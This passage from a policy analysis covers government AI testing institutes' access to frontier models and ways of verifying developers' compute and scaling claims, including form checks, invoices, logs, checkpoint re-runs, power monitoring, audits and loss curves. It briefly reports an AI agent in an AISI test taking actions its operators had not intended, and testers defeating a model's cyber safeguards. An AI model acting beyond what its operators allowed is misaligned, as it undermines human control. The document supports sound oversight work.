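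It can also be hard to establish which model the testers examined. Institutes usually access a model through an interface the developer runs, and the developer may keep changing the model until its release. In 2026, AISI's experts took six hours to find an attack that defeated the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI could not confirm that the final ones worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration fault. The public learned of the problem because OpenAI reported it in its system card.

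### The case for voluntary access

Supporters of the current arrangement argue that developers are more candid with a partner than with a regulator. The evidence supports this, at least on safeguards. A company that expected a fine for every weakness would have little incentive to give testers its unfinished filters and the reasoning behind them. A careful lawyer will make sure that a developer filling in the EU's documentation form writes no more than the form asks for.

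The arrangement is also fast. OpenAI fixed its agent in a day, whereas the AI Office was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies in December. The comparison somewhat overstates the institutes' advantage in speed, because a company has its own reasons to fix a flaw in its product quickly but no reason to hurry a reply that may be used against it.

The institutes can also offer companies expertise in return, because they work with national security agencies, whose staff know more about weapons and foreign hackers than most companies do. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release and with attracting skilled people despite paying less than industry.

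Security can also be a reason for a company to withhold information. AISI had its own incident in 2026, when an AI agent in one of its tests took actions its operators had not intended. Narayan told Parliament that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access in that test, and that it stopped the activity, investigated and published the results. AISI is now tightening its controls. A developer could reasonably want to see those controls working before sharing the results of its scaling experiments, which would be worth far more to a competitor than a few weeks' access to a model.

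Smith's argument is more political. She says Britain has no developer of general-purpose models and cannot risk deterring foreign ones. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. These figures are weak evidence against a duty to give AISI access, because the UK had no such duty at the time. Something else must have caused the UK delays, and the same may be true of some of those in the EU.

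### Late, limited and interrupted access

Critics reply that an arrangement based on goodwill lasts only as long as companies choose to cooperate. Early results from the Bletchley commitments were discouraging. In April 2024, five months after the summit, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet given AISI a model to test before release. Anthropic did so within a few months, with the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

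A more serious interruption came in September 2026, when the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who conclude that AISI can no longer take its position for granted. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest models, after work with developers and the US government.

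The seventeen-day interruption would have left testers with less than two weeks if a developer had planned to give them a month before release. A British law might not have prevented the interruption, since American companies would have had to choose between the demands of two governments. But it would have given them a legal reason to refuse the White House's request, which was informal as far as the public record shows.

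CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Such an arrangement would not reduce what developers give CAISI, and might increase it, but it would make CAISI's published findings harder for others to rely on.

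Developers also influence what the public sees. On 30 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, told Prime Minister Andy Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Some redactions are legitimate, because a description of a weakness can help an attacker, but readers who see only the redacted version have to trust that these redactions were legitimate.

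Burnham's preparation for that hearing shows how much the government depends on what companies tell it. Two days earlier he spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the Prime Minister's Office says he pressed both on what they were seeing in their own research. AISI then wrote to him that companies were using AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development", though it called the extent highly uncertain. The passages Burnham read out do not identify the evidence. Dated training records could reduce that uncertainty by showing whether developers need less compute over time to reach a given loss.

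The British government has begun to discuss evidence of this kind. The Cabinet Office describes "AI verification" as a way to check claims about how companies developed, tested and assessed their systems, and promises to explain in the coming months how it will support the field. Burnham told the committee that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the country should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" alone. AISI is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Requiring developers to keep their job logs and loss curves would be a modest addition to those standards, and would preserve the records in case Parliament later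 gave someone the power to demand them.

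## Checking a reported compute figure

An official who wants to check a compute figure should start with the completed Model Documentation Form, then consult records that other companies hold, and ask for the developer's logs and checkpoints last. Each step takes more time and legal authority than the one before, so the official can stop once the figure looks sound.

### Testing the form against itself

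For the example model, the form lists 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute and 3 × 10^5 H100-days of chip time. An H100 at peak speed performs about 8.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so that much chip time could have produced at most 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The reported compute is 43% of this maximum, which is the implied utilisation. Because the chip time is rounded, it could be anywhere from 37% to 51%. Allowing for rounding in the compute figure as well widens the range to 35% to 54%. This is within the usual 20% to 60%, so nothing looks wrong.

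The form has no field for utilisation, but if the developer gives a value when describing how it measured compute, the official can check whether that value falls within the range.

The table shows how the same test would turn out if the developer had misreported.

| What the developer reports | Compute (FLOP) | Chip time (H100-days) | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both figures honestly | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^5 | 37% to 51% |
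| 20% too little compute | 8.8 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^5 | 29% to 41% |
| A third of the compute | 3.6 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^5 | 12% to 17% |
| A third of the compute and of the chip time | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^5 | 28% to 44% |

A regulator can detect a threefold understatement of compute by comparing the reported figure with the reported chip time, provided the chip time is accurate. The comparison fails if the developer has altered both figures to match.

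The 20% understatement also passes, although it takes the example model below the EU threshold. For a dense model, the official can also check the figure against the parameter (P) and token (D) fields. The formula 6 · P · D gives between 1.0 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP after rounding, so a reported 8.8 × 10^24 is too low. However, the European Commission offers the formula only as an approximation for some dense models, and the gap is within the 30% margin of error the Commission accepts. The official therefore can't show a violation, but has good reason to ask how the developer calculated its figure.

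An accurate compute figure can still imply a low utilisation. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox et al., 2026) describes how the company Gensyn trained a small language model at a utilisation of only about 5%. Gensyn used slower arithmetic so that other people could repeat the training exactly. On the form, its accurate figures would have looked like a large understatement of the compute used.

The calculation above assumes 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, the same entries would imply a utilisation of about 21%. The training-time and compute fields may also cover different work. Oliver and Bommasani ask developers to describe the period that the training time covers, which might be pre-training alone. But the compute figure for a systemic-risk model also includes later training and the generation of private synthetic data.

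For a mixture-of-experts model, using the form's total parameter count in 6 · P · D gives a figure that is far too high. The official can instead divide the reported compute by six times the number of tokens to get the number of active parameters, which the developer can then confirm or explain. For the earlier trillion-parameter example, 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP and 15 trillion tokens give 50 billion active parameters. The chip-time test doesn't use the parameter count, so it works for both dense and mixture-of-experts models.

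The official can also use the form to estimate the number of chips. Dividing 3 × 10^5 H100-days by 40 days gives 7,500, or between 5,600 and 10,000 allowing for rounding in both figures. The official can check that estimate with someone who sold, rented or powered the chips.

### Records the developer does not control

**Cloud invoices** are the best outside source if the developer rented its chips. The example run took 320,000 H100-days, or about 7.7 million chip-hours, and the invoices should cover at least that many. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, chip types and power draw for commercial reasons, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The AI Office would have to ask the developer for its copies of the invoices or ask the cloud company to share its records voluntarily.

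*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies report to the US Commerce Department twice a year. They would calculate each customer's FLOP with the hardware-based formula and check the total against the chip-hours they had billed. They would also need to share information with one another, because a customer can rent from several companies. A cloud company knows its chip-hours precisely but may have to estimate utilisation, so its report would be better evidence of chip time than of FLOP.

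Sales records help less. They show the maximum number of chips a developer could have used, so they can reveal an overstated compute figure, but an understated figure will always fall below that maximum. If a developer owns 100,000 chips and reports using 7,500, the official has to find out what the other 92,500 were used for to check the report.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) explains that the energy a site consumed also limits the work its chips could have done, because every operation uses energy. An H100 draws 700 watts, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). At that rate, the chips in the example run would use about 5,400 megawatt-hours, before cooling and other equipment. If the developer had reported only 1 × 10^5 H100-days, its chips could have used at most about 2,500 megawatt-hours,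 and a metered figure of 6,500 megawatt-hours in the energy field would need explaining.

A power figure is a poor guide to the number of operations. Gensyn's chips drew about half their maximum power while doing about a twentieth of the arithmetic they could. Regulators also can't tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, by power use alone.

Satellite images are an even rougher check on reported compute. They can confirm that a data centre exists, and the heat it gives off suggests its size, but they don't show which model the chips were training.

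Outside estimates of compute can catch very large errors. If Epoch AI put the example model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP with its smallest margin, a factor of 3, the true figure could be anywhere from 3.7 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate would barely expose a threefold understatement, though it would expose a tenfold one. Epoch AI also bases many of its estimates on details the developer published, so they are not always independent.

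### Reading the logs

If doubt remains, the official should ask for the job log, add up the chip-hours, and compare the total with the form and any invoices. The official can also check the training program's records, which show how many tokens it processed at each step. In the example run, 15 trillion tokens in 40 days is about 4.3 million tokens a second, or 540 per chip, and the average speed in the records should be close to that.

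The official could also ask engineers to run the program on a few chips for an hour and measure its speed. A small test tends to overstate the speed per chip of the full run, so the result is closer to a ceiling than to an average. When Donaghy and colleagues trained their model with ordinary software, utilisation was 40.5% on eight chips and 26.6% on 48, because the chips spent more time exchanging data over a slow network.

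Gaps in a log are normal. Gensyn's run used only 48 chips, but faults and other engineering problems split it into seven parts over 29.5 days. A log showing 8,000 chips working for 40 days without interruption would be more surprising than one with gaps. The official should ask for the log of every part, and for any separate logs of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data.

### Re-running part of the training

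Because a log is a file on the developer's computers, an official may want stronger evidence that it is genuine. The official could repeat the training to see whether it produces the same model, but Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, rule this out as routine practice because a government would need as much computing power as all the developers it checked.

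Repeating a run exactly is also difficult. Computers round numbers after almost every operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result, and different chips add in different orders. Even an honest re-run may therefore not match the original, as *Hawkeye* (2026) points out.

Researchers have developed ways to check a training run by re-running only small parts of it. The developer keeps checkpoints and a record of the data used between them. The checker loads one checkpoint, trains on the recorded data, and measures how much the result differs from the next checkpoint. A difference that is small compared with how far the parameters moved between the two checkpoints suggests that the segment is genuine.

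The checker picks segments at random. If one segment in ten were false, the probability that 30 picks would include at least one false segment is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. The number of picks needed doesn't grow with the length of the run, which makes the method attractive for very large models.

Re-running confirms that the declared training took place, but it does not detect undeclared training. A developer that wants to stay below a compute threshold has no reason to invent training and would be more likely to leave some out. Checkpoints can also help detect omissions if they form an unbroken chain from the random starting parameters to the released model, since any missing training would leave a gap. But generating private synthetic data changes no parameters, so it leaves no trace in the chain even though it counts towards the EU total.

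The other approach is compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of what all its chips did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how inspectors could check the register and then see whether the unexplained chip-hours were enough for a forbidden run. The paper describes this as difficult overall, partly because any re-running of the recorded work would have to take place in a data centre that both sides trusted.

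### What researchers have demonstrated

Much of this research goes back to a design in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the parameters held in their memory, developers would keep a transcript of each training run, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build up a large hidden stock. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and match the snapshots to the transcripts. Shavit presented the design as a list of problems to solve. One is that companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the security features the design requires.

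Choi and colleagues worked on the transcripts and found that a model predicts a piece of text unusually well just after training on it, and that the effect then fades. A checker can therefore test whether each checkpoint shows this improvement on the data that the developer says it had just used. The test takes little enough compute to apply to every segment, so the checker can re-run only the suspicious ones. The added compute was as little as 1.3% of the original, which for the example model would be about 4,000 H100-days, or 1,000 chips for four days. They describe their methods as heuristic, meaning that the methods worked in experiments but have not been proven to work in general. The checker also has to see the model and its data.

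In a later paper, *SciCheck* (2026), the person training the model calculates a short digital fingerprint of the checkpoints at the end of each pass through the data and records it on a ledger. The segments to be re-run are drawn only afterwards, so the trainer can't change the records to suit the draw. The trainer then keeps only the chosen segments, which reduces the storage problem. But developers often train large language models on most of their data only once, so they would have to divide the run into shorter stages to get the same benefit.

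*ReplayAudit* (2026) applies a similar idea to fine-tuning. In one test, the checker drew ten steps at random from sealed records, accepted the first seven, and stopped at the eighth.

Gensyn went furthest by making its training exactly repeatable. The company fixed the order of every calculation, published a fingerprint for each of about 81,000 steps, and released the data and regular checkpoints. Anyone can re-run a step on an ordinary computer and see whether the result is identical. However, the training ran about five times slower than with ordinary software, so the example run would take 200 days instead of 40. A company competing to release a model would not accept that delay voluntarily.

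Other researchers monitor the hardware from outside. Training usually alternates about once a second between heavy computation and an exchange of data, so a data centre's power use rises and falls regularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that, when the operator wasn't trying to hide training, detected at least 96% of training runs in simulated power readings, with false alarms in 1% of cases. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes using a sensor on a single chip to tell training apart from the work its operator had declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all data entering and leaving a data centre, so that inspectors could later ask for the originals.

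| Method | Largest test | What it could establish about compute |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshots saved by chips | None, only a design | Which training run a chip worked on |
| Transcripts tested for recently used data | Small language models, including one with 1 billion parameters | That the developer trained on the data it listed |
| Sealed records and random re-runs | Fine-tuning of a model with 7 billion parameters | That the recorded steps took place |
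| Exactly repeatable training | A full run of about 4 × 10^21 FLOP | The number of steps and tokens |
| Power and current sensors | Simulated data centres and one real chip | That training took place, but not how much |
| Fingerprints of network traffic | None, only a design | Whether declared work matches the data that went in and out |

The example run used about 2,800 times as much compute as Gensyn's. No regulator appears to use any of these methods yet.

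Cryptography might eventually let a developer prove a claim without showing its records. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a way for a developer to prove how well a finished model performs on an auditor's test without revealing the model. The method is efficient because it leaves out the training run, so it can't confirm how much compute the run used.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists three approaches that need no new technology: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. How well these approaches work depends on how many people know the truth and how willing those people are to tell it. An official could still learn a lot by asking several engineers separately how many chips a run used and for how long.

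### Who could look?

Officials could examine the records at the developer's offices or data centres. China does something similar for its statistics on computing capacity, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026). Operators report every quarter, officials make random visits to at least a tenth of machine rooms, and provincial authorities check the electricity meters. These visits establish how much computing equipment exists but don't cover individual training runs. In the EU, a visit would normally need the developer's agreement.

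An outside auditor can spend longer with a company and bring in specialists. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, but the developer will choose and pay the auditor. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that this arrangement has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. They want auditors to be paid in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, like the one the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal.

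A secure data room is a compromise that companies already use in mergers. The developer places its records in an isolated system where a few approved officials or auditors can analyse them but not take them away. The weakness is that the company decides what goes in, so the official should choose the material instead, for example by picking ten days of the run at random and asking for the complete logs and invoices for those days.

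Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four levels by how much confidence the audits justify. The table shows what each level would involve for compute. The dates are their estimates from January 2026, and for the two highest levels they assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Evidence about compute | Feasible from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | The company's statements about training | Already |
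| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Samples of training logs, and records of how the company allocated its compute | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Detailed logs and full compute accounting, with cryptographic proof of where the records came from | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Logs that reveal tampering, checks on the chips, inspections at short notice | Possibly late 2027 |

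They recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Auditors at these levels cannot detect a training run that the company conceals, and they accept that auditors will probably have to take claims about compute on trust. Level 3 is the first at which an auditor could state that no undisclosed run had exceeded a given threshold.

A level 2 auditor could check a single reported compute figure by comparing the log samples they would already have with the cloud company's invoices. That should catch a careless figure and many dishonest ones, even if it can't rule out a hidden run elsewhere.

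### Secrets, cost and expertise

Developers' strongest objection is that inspection could leak their secrets. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers. Companies can have auditors work on their premises or on monitored devices, and can show each auditor only part of the material. Newer tools may let outsiders run tests without seeing the model. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

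The strength of a company's case for refusing access depends on what the auditor needs. Job logs and invoices are commercially sensitive, but they wouldn't let a competitor copy the model. Re-running a segment of training requires the parameters, the data and the training program, which are the company's most valuable assets, so an official should have a specific reason to ask for a re-run. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

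Cost is a weaker objection for the largest models. Training at 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions of dollars by Epoch AI's estimate, so even a $1 million audit would add only a few per cent to that cost, and the audit would cover much more than compute. Comparing logs with invoices should cost far less. The objection is stronger against methods that slow down training, as Gensyn's does.

The shortage of experts is harder to overcome. Many of the people who understand large training runs work for the developers or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could take on narrow technical tasks under an independent lead auditor who owns no shares in the company. They also propose training academic researchers, accrediting auditors, and letting specialist firms work together on one audit. While these measures are being put in place, an official with no engineering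 background can do the calculations on the form, and the few available experts can concentrate on developers whose figures are inconsistent.

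## Checking a claim about scaling

A claim about scaling is a prediction, for example that ten times the compute will cut the loss to 1.8, whereas a compute figure describes a completed training run. Invoices and job logs can't confirm the prediction. The evidence for it is the losses of the smaller runs it is based on, and no rule specifically requires developers to report those losses.

### The formula

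Researchers commonly write the scaling law for a language model as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of pre-training, N is the number of parameters (P in the compute formulas earlier), and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents α and β determine how fast they shrink as N and D grow. If α is 0.3, for example, a model with ten times as many parameters has about half as much extra loss from its limited size.

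The developer chooses N and D and measures the loss, L. It has to estimate the other five values, E, A, B, α and β, by training many models and finding the values that best fit the results. An official with a completed Model Documentation Form has N and D for one finished model, but not L, so they can't estimate the five values. Even if the developer added the loss, the official would have one equation with five unknowns. The runs that could supply the other equations are mostly exploratory, so the EU also leaves them out of the compute count.

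### Two laws that fit the same runs

Suppose a developer discloses the losses of three runs, each with 20 training tokens per parameter. Two different scaling laws fit these losses. Both have E = 1.7 and α = β = 0.3, but the first has A = 301 and B = 246, and the second has A = 100 and B = 739. Most of the avoidable loss comes from the model being too small under the first law, but from a shortage of data under the second.

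| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss, first law | Loss, second law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Disclosed | 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| Disclosed | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| Planned, larger model | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.83 | 1.88 |
| Planned, more data | 100 billion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.88 | 1.83 |

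If the developer is running out of text and plans to use ten times the compute on a larger model, the first law predicts about three times as much improvement as the second. The disclosed runs can't show which law is right, because the developer always increased parameters and tokens together, and more runs at the same ratio wouldn't change that. A run with 10 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens would help, since the first law predicts a loss of 2.05 and the second 1.95. It would take a tenth of the compute of the largest disclosed run.

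Real measurements are also noisy, so developers need many more than five runs to estimate five unknowns with any confidence.

### The Chinchilla constants

A well-known error in a scaling law came to light because outsiders recovered the data points. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find out how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training data. They estimated the best model size for the compute DeepMind had used on an earlier model, Gopher, with three methods. The first two gave 67 billion and 63 billion parameters, and the third, which fitted the formula above, gave 40 billion. The team then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed Gopher despite being a quarter of its size.

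*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) included the fitted constants of its scaling formula and a chart with a coloured dot for each training run, but not the underlying numbers. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI reconstructed the data for about 240 runs from the chart's image file. The position of each dot gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss. They fitted the same formula to the reconstructed data and got different constants.

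| | E | A | B | α | β | Loss for the example model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit, 2022 | 1.69 | 406 | 411 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 1.84 |
| Re-analysis, 2024 | 1.817 | 482 | 2,085 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 1.92 |

The last column applies each set of constants to the example model from the earlier sections, which has 120 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The losses would only be realistic if its developer had used DeepMind's data and methods, but the comparison shows how much the constants matter. The model's loss is 0.15 above the floor, E, with the original constants and 0.10 above it with the new ones. An official relying on the 2022 formula would have overestimated how much further scaling could reduce the loss.

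Besiroglu and colleagues found that DeepMind's original constants fitted the plotted points poorly. The stated margins of error were also implausibly narrow. Justifying them would have taken more than 600,000 runs, and DeepMind had probably carried out fewer than 500. The new fit agreed with DeepMind's other two methods, and the DeepMind team later confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early.

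The DeepMind team had no apparent reason to mislead anyone, yet the mistake went uncorrected for two years in a paper that other developers used to plan their models. In their re-analysis, Besiroglu and colleagues could check the fit, but they had to trust that the plotted points were accurate and that DeepMind hadn't left out inconvenient runs.

### What a regulator would have to receive

To check a scaling claim, an official would need at least:

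1. the loss for a series of runs of different sizes, measured on the same text, with model size and data varied separately in some of them
2. the training data and settings of each run
3. the runs that the developer left out of the fit, and why
4. the prediction, as the developer recorded it before the large run.

Training settings can change the conclusion of a scaling study. In 2020, a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan concluded that developers should put most of any extra compute into larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues later concluded that parameters and tokens should grow about equally. They attributed the disagreement partly to the earlier team's learning-rate schedule, which controls how strongly the program adjusts the parameters at each stage of a run.

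The data matters at least as much. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined model designs and public data sets from each year between 2019 and 2025 in small training runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. At 10^19 FLOP, better data had improved efficiency by a factor of 12.0 and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. If a developer switches to better data between its small runs and its large one, an official who sees only the losses may credit the improvement to scale. Because their models had trained on different data, Patel and Han compared them on a set of ten fairly easy tests rather than by loss on a fixed text.

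A developer may have a good reason to leave a run out, such as a hardware fault that spoiled it. But a developer with 30 small runs can usually find 20 that lie on a smooth curve. An official could count the test runs in the job log.

A prediction is only a test if the developer makes it before the training run, since a developer can adjust five constants to fit a result it already knows. To keep the forecast private until the run is over, the developer could send the regulator a digital fingerprint of the document beforehand and the document itself afterwards.

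OpenAI came close to publishing such a forecast in 2023. Its technical report on GPT-4 compared the model's final loss with a prediction from runs that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI stated that it had made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using any partial results, but readers could not verify the date. It kept the amount of compute secret by setting GPT-4's to 1 and expressing the smaller runs as fractions of that. Those fractions are enough to check the shape of the curve for a law that relates loss to compute alone.

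All four items would go far beyond the "description" of a scaling law that the EU's Measure 7.5 gives as an example.

### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI's November 2026 release supplied part of the first item. Pachocki published the losses of the company's base models (models after pre-training, before any further training) from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and the loss of an unreleased internal model. OpenAI tested every model on the same private code, which it had kept out of training.

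The chart orders the models by date and doesn't show compute. Raschka wrote that he would still love to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. OpenAI doesn't appear to have released the models' parameter counts, training tokens, small test runs or earlier forecasts either. In one respect, it gave outsiders less information than in 2023, when they could at least see the relative compute.

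Pachocki published the figures to support a proposal. According to Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

Cotra and Denain at METR calculated that loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than before, leaving out the internal model. The ratio depends on how one fits the lines, and METR's range runs from about four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). On the sevenfold fit, loss fell by at most 0.09 between the start of 2022 and February 2026, and by about 0.12 in the following nine months.

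Loss normally falls more and more slowly as compute grows steadily, so an accelerating fall suggests that something changed. OpenAI may have begun increasing compute faster, found better methods or data, or measured the newer models differently.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, offers an undramatic explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pre-training for two years. It then fixed the problems, applied two years of accumulated research all at once, and made use of compute that had become available in the meantime. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms, as two years of research coming to fruition.

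Some of the individual losses fit this account. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 had barely improved on GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, and that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 was a larger model from early 2025, so part of the 2026 drop in loss only returned OpenAI to a level it had already reached.

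If the fast decline came from a company catching up, it should end fairly soon, because a company can only catch up once. If AI systems are speeding up the research, the decline could continue or get faster. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to a burst of advances in training methods, perhaps as early as 2027. Knowing each model's compute would help to separate these explanations, and small runs comparing old and new methods at equal compute would help even more.

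Measurement could account for part of the pattern. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how the developer divides text into tokens. OpenAI changed its method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. If the newer method produces longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, which would make the early part of the curve look flatter than it was. The change wouldn't explain the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the method again. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspected a measurement artefact. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but notes that OpenAI acknowledged the test set was small.

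Another objection is that newer models train on more code, so a test on code makes them look better than they are. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, checked this on 19 models whose parameters are public. Losses on code, web text and other material were strongly correlated, and the choice of test text made little difference to his results. This weakens the objection, but OpenAI's test set is its own code, and if its recent models wrote some of that code, its style might be unusually easy for them to predict.

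| Conclusion | Could outsiders test it? |
|---|---|
| The published losses fall faster from early 2026 | Yes, by fitting lines to the published points |
| Capability scores sped up at the same time | Yes, and two indexes show no such break |
| A test on code gives a misleading picture | Only on models with public parameters |
| OpenAI measured the losses correctly | No, because the test text is private |
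| More compute, better data or better methods caused the change | No, because OpenAI didn't provide the details of each run |
| OpenAI's own scaling law predicted the losses | No, because it published no forecasts |

The second row refers to the capability indexes of Epoch AI and METR, which combine scores from many tests. On 5 December three METR researchers offered a hypothesis to explain the mismatch, in a note that had less review than METR's usual reports. As Techkoll summarises it, models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, for example to reason through a problem. Getting better at this can raise test scores while the base model's loss hardly changes, and OpenAI's models have relied on this skill and on better base models in different proportions over time.

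Anthropic followed with its own loss curve on 4 December. Each company measured loss on its own code, so only the slopes are comparable, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though METR found the change less clear than at OpenAI. That may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. Anthropic's curve is modest evidence that the acceleration isn't just a quirk of OpenAI's test set.

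### Would capability tests serve regulators better?

Regulators care about loss mainly as a sign of what a model can do, so it seems reasonable to test capabilities directly. The main argument for this is that loss doesn't reflect the effect of reinforcement learning. Anthropic's article compares several OpenAI models on both measures, and oaoage reproduces the figures.

| Model | Approximate pre-training loss | Capability index (AECI) |
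|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

An official with only the losses would have seen almost no difference between GPT-4o and o3 and picked GPT-4.5 as the most capable of the four. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with nearly identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140.

Ivanov estimated the size of this blind spot. Using models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he fitted a line that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its base model's loss and its release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. Overall, the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half the progress (52%, range 35% to 75%) would have continued with no improvement in loss. Ivanov concludes that a limit on loss could at most halve the pace of progress, if the result also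 holds for closed models, which he considers far from certain.

Kaplan has two further objections to using loss as a limit. First, a developer can change the number by arranging training or formatting the test differently. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have an infinite loss however capable it was. Second, a limit on loss would encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. These are strong objections to a limit, but weaker ones to simply reporting loss to a regulator, although a developer that wanted to look less advanced could still manipulate the figure.

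Tests have a different weakness because they come after the decision to train. By the time officials can test a model, the developer has spent the money, holds the parameters and may already be using the model internally. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the test results for the example model would arrive almost five months after pre-training ended. Testing saved checkpoints would give earlier warning, but only once the run was under way. A scaling forecast exists before the run starts, when a regulator could still ask for stronger security or a smaller first step. Kaplan agrees that loss can help forecast a model's strength after pre-training.

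Tests also stop measuring improvement once models solve nearly every task in them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Lorica observes that loss has remained useful for longer than many tests, which have become obsolete.

The case for a loss forecast is weakest when the forecast has to be translated into abilities. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said of OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. An official told to expect a loss of 0.75 wouldn't know whether the model could carry out a cyberattack.

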